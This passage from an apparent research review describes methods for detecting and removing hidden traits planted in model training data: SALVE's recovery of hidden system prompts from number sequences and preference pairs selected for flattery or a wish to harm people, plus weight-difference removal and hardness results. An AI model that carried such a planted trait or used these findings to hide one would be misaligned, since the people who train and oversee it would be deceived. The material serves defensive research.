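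In an audit of 100 edits, 94 had kept the correct label. But an edit that removes one pattern may alter something else, and when several patterns occur in the same text, the program usually removes them together. The measured effect is therefore an upper limit for each pattern. The search also can't find shortcuts that can't be expressed in a short piece of code, such as a topic or a writing style.

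*UNMASK* also applied the first stage to RewardBench2, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers. On the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly, with an odds ratio of 161. On the questions that test precise instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate patterns passed, which could mean that there was no shortcut or that the code couldn't express it.

The repeated test in the first step can't show whether selection made a pattern predictive, because both parts of the data come from the same collection.

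### Recovering a hidden trait

*UNMASK* would miss a pattern like a fondness for owls hidden in thousands of preference pairs. Hu and colleagues look for such traits with SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization), which keeps a model's weights fixed and searches for the system prompt under which the model best fits a suspicious dataset.

The reason this can work is easiest to see for data that a model wrote with a hidden prompt s*. If we measure the average loss on those data with some other prompt s, then

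loss(s) − loss(s*) = relative entropy between the outputs with s* and with s

Relative entropy is never negative, so no prompt fits the data better than the hidden one. Hu and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, no other prompt fits equally well. The proof assumes unlimited, unfiltered data, and real experiments meet neither assumption.

Trying every possible text is infeasible, so SALVE first optimises a soft prompt, a list of 128 vectors that take the place of words and can be adjusted smoothly by gradient descent. It then uses the soft prompt as the system prompt and prompts the model to repeat its instructions. The model writes sixteen possible sentences for each of four partial prompts. SALVE keeps the four results that best fit a sample of the data and extends them for up to twelve rounds.

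Hu and colleagues tested this on number sequences from a model told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. Seven methods that adjust the text directly never recovered a prompt that did. An earlier method that also has the model put a soft prompt into words succeeded in 17 runs, so that step, rather than the search over sentences, seems to account for most of the success.

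The harder test used their two sets of preference pairs from logit-linear selection, one favoring flattery and the other favoring a wish to harm people. They ran SALVE three times on each set with each of five models. A language model was then given each recovered prompt and generated five guesses about what training on the data would do, and another model judged whether any guess matched the trait. They repeated this ten times and recorded the success rate.

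| Model | Success with the flattery pairs, in three runs |
| --- | --- |
| OLMo-2-1B | 100%, 0%, 90% |
| Rnj-1 | 60%, 100%, 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0%, 10%, 80% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90%, 0%, 0% |

Random pairs almost always scored near zero, so a high score is good evidence that the data contains a trait. A low score is only weak evidence that the trait is absent, because a third of the runs on data with the trait scored 10% or less. Failed runs can also produce misleading prompts, such as an OLMo-2 prompt that told the model to make its answers mean and a Qwen prompt that was largely about pictures of cats. It is therefore important to run the search several times and read all the results.

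Hu and colleagues' theory covers the selected pairs less well than the number sequences. They prove that the selection prompt gives the best fit if each pair's label reflects the size of its score, but not that it is the only prompt that does so, and their experiments used ordinary labels instead. They also studied only datasets built to contain a hidden trait. A single prompt may describe only the strongest effect in a dataset, so a weaker effect could go unnoticed.

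SALVE finds a trait but does not remove it. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, try to do both using changes in a model's weights. One teacher with an unknown trait writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, and a separate copy of the same base model is fine-tuned on each. The trait should change the weights in nearly the same way every time, while the changes from learning each task's skills should differ. The method therefore divides the average change in each direction by its variance across tasks. For example, a trait with an average of 1 and a variance of 0.01 would score 100, while a skill with an average of 10 and a variance of 25 would score 0.4.

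They calculated this direction from nine tasks and subtracted it from the weight changes of a tenth. This removed the learned preference for an animal with almost no loss of skill. Subtracting several times too much instead made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, which an investigator could use to discover the trait. The experiments used one model and one type of trait. The method returns a direction even when there is no trait to find, and it needs several datasets from the same source. Someone with a single selected dataset would have to use SALVE or a similar method.

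### Limits on computation

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* that, if another problem is as hard as they assume, there are cases where no algorithm can separate spurious features from stable ones, even with enough data. They consider data from several environments and look for the combination of features whose relation to the label is the same in every environment.

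In the problem assumed to be hard, the label depends on one hidden combination of a few features out of many. A moderate amount of data determines the combination, and a program can find it by trying every possibility. The assumption is that no program can find even a rough approximation in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Trying every possibility soon becomes impractical, since there are 4,845 ways to choose 4 features out of 20 but about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 out of 1,000.

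Zhou and colleagues then add one spurious feature to each example:

W = μ · Y + noise

where μ differs between environments. The hidden combination keeps its relation to the label, while W does not. Any fast program that found the stable combination would also have solved the original problem, which contradicts the assumption. Two environments are enough for the argument.

The assumption resembles a well-studied one about finding a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random network. But Zhou and colleagues do not claim that theirs follows directly from existing results about that problem, so the theorem is only as secure as the assumption. The difficulty lies entirely in finding the core feature. The spurious feature W is easy to detect because its covariance with the label differs between environments, so the theorem gives no reason to think that removing a known watermark is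 hard.

Their other results bear more directly on selection. In a simplified model in which environments differ only in how strongly the label affects the spurious features, they prove that no amount of data identifies the stable features if those effects are the same everywhere. This is the situation with two collectors who both keep one watermarked cat in five. If the effects do differ, the number of examples needed per environment grows in proportion to

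k(d − k) / (m · γ²)

where d is the number of features, k the number of stable ones, m the number of environments and γ the size of the difference between them. Halving the difference quadruples the data required. The environments also have to differ in enough ways. The condition that guarantees success requires at least d − k + 1 of them, or 17 for 20 features of which 4 are stable, although fewer can suffice if the spurious features vary together.

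In artificial data with 20 features, trying every combination of features needed up to 27 times fewer examples than the best fast method. The evidence from photographs is harder to interpret. On Waterbirds, a method that looks for stable features had a worst-group accuracy of 74% in a "low diversity" setting and 86% in a "high diversity" one, which Zhou and colleagues created by weakening the correlation between label and background shared by all environments. Ordinary training improved even more, from 68% to 84%, so much of the gain probably came from the weaker correlation.

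In practice, they suggest comparing each feature's correlation with the label across environments before collecting more data. The correlation between watermarks and dogs was 0.67 for the collector who kept one in five of the watermarked cats and unmarked dogs, and 0.43 for the one who kept two in five. A muzzle that identifies the animal perfectly has a correlation of 1 in both collections.
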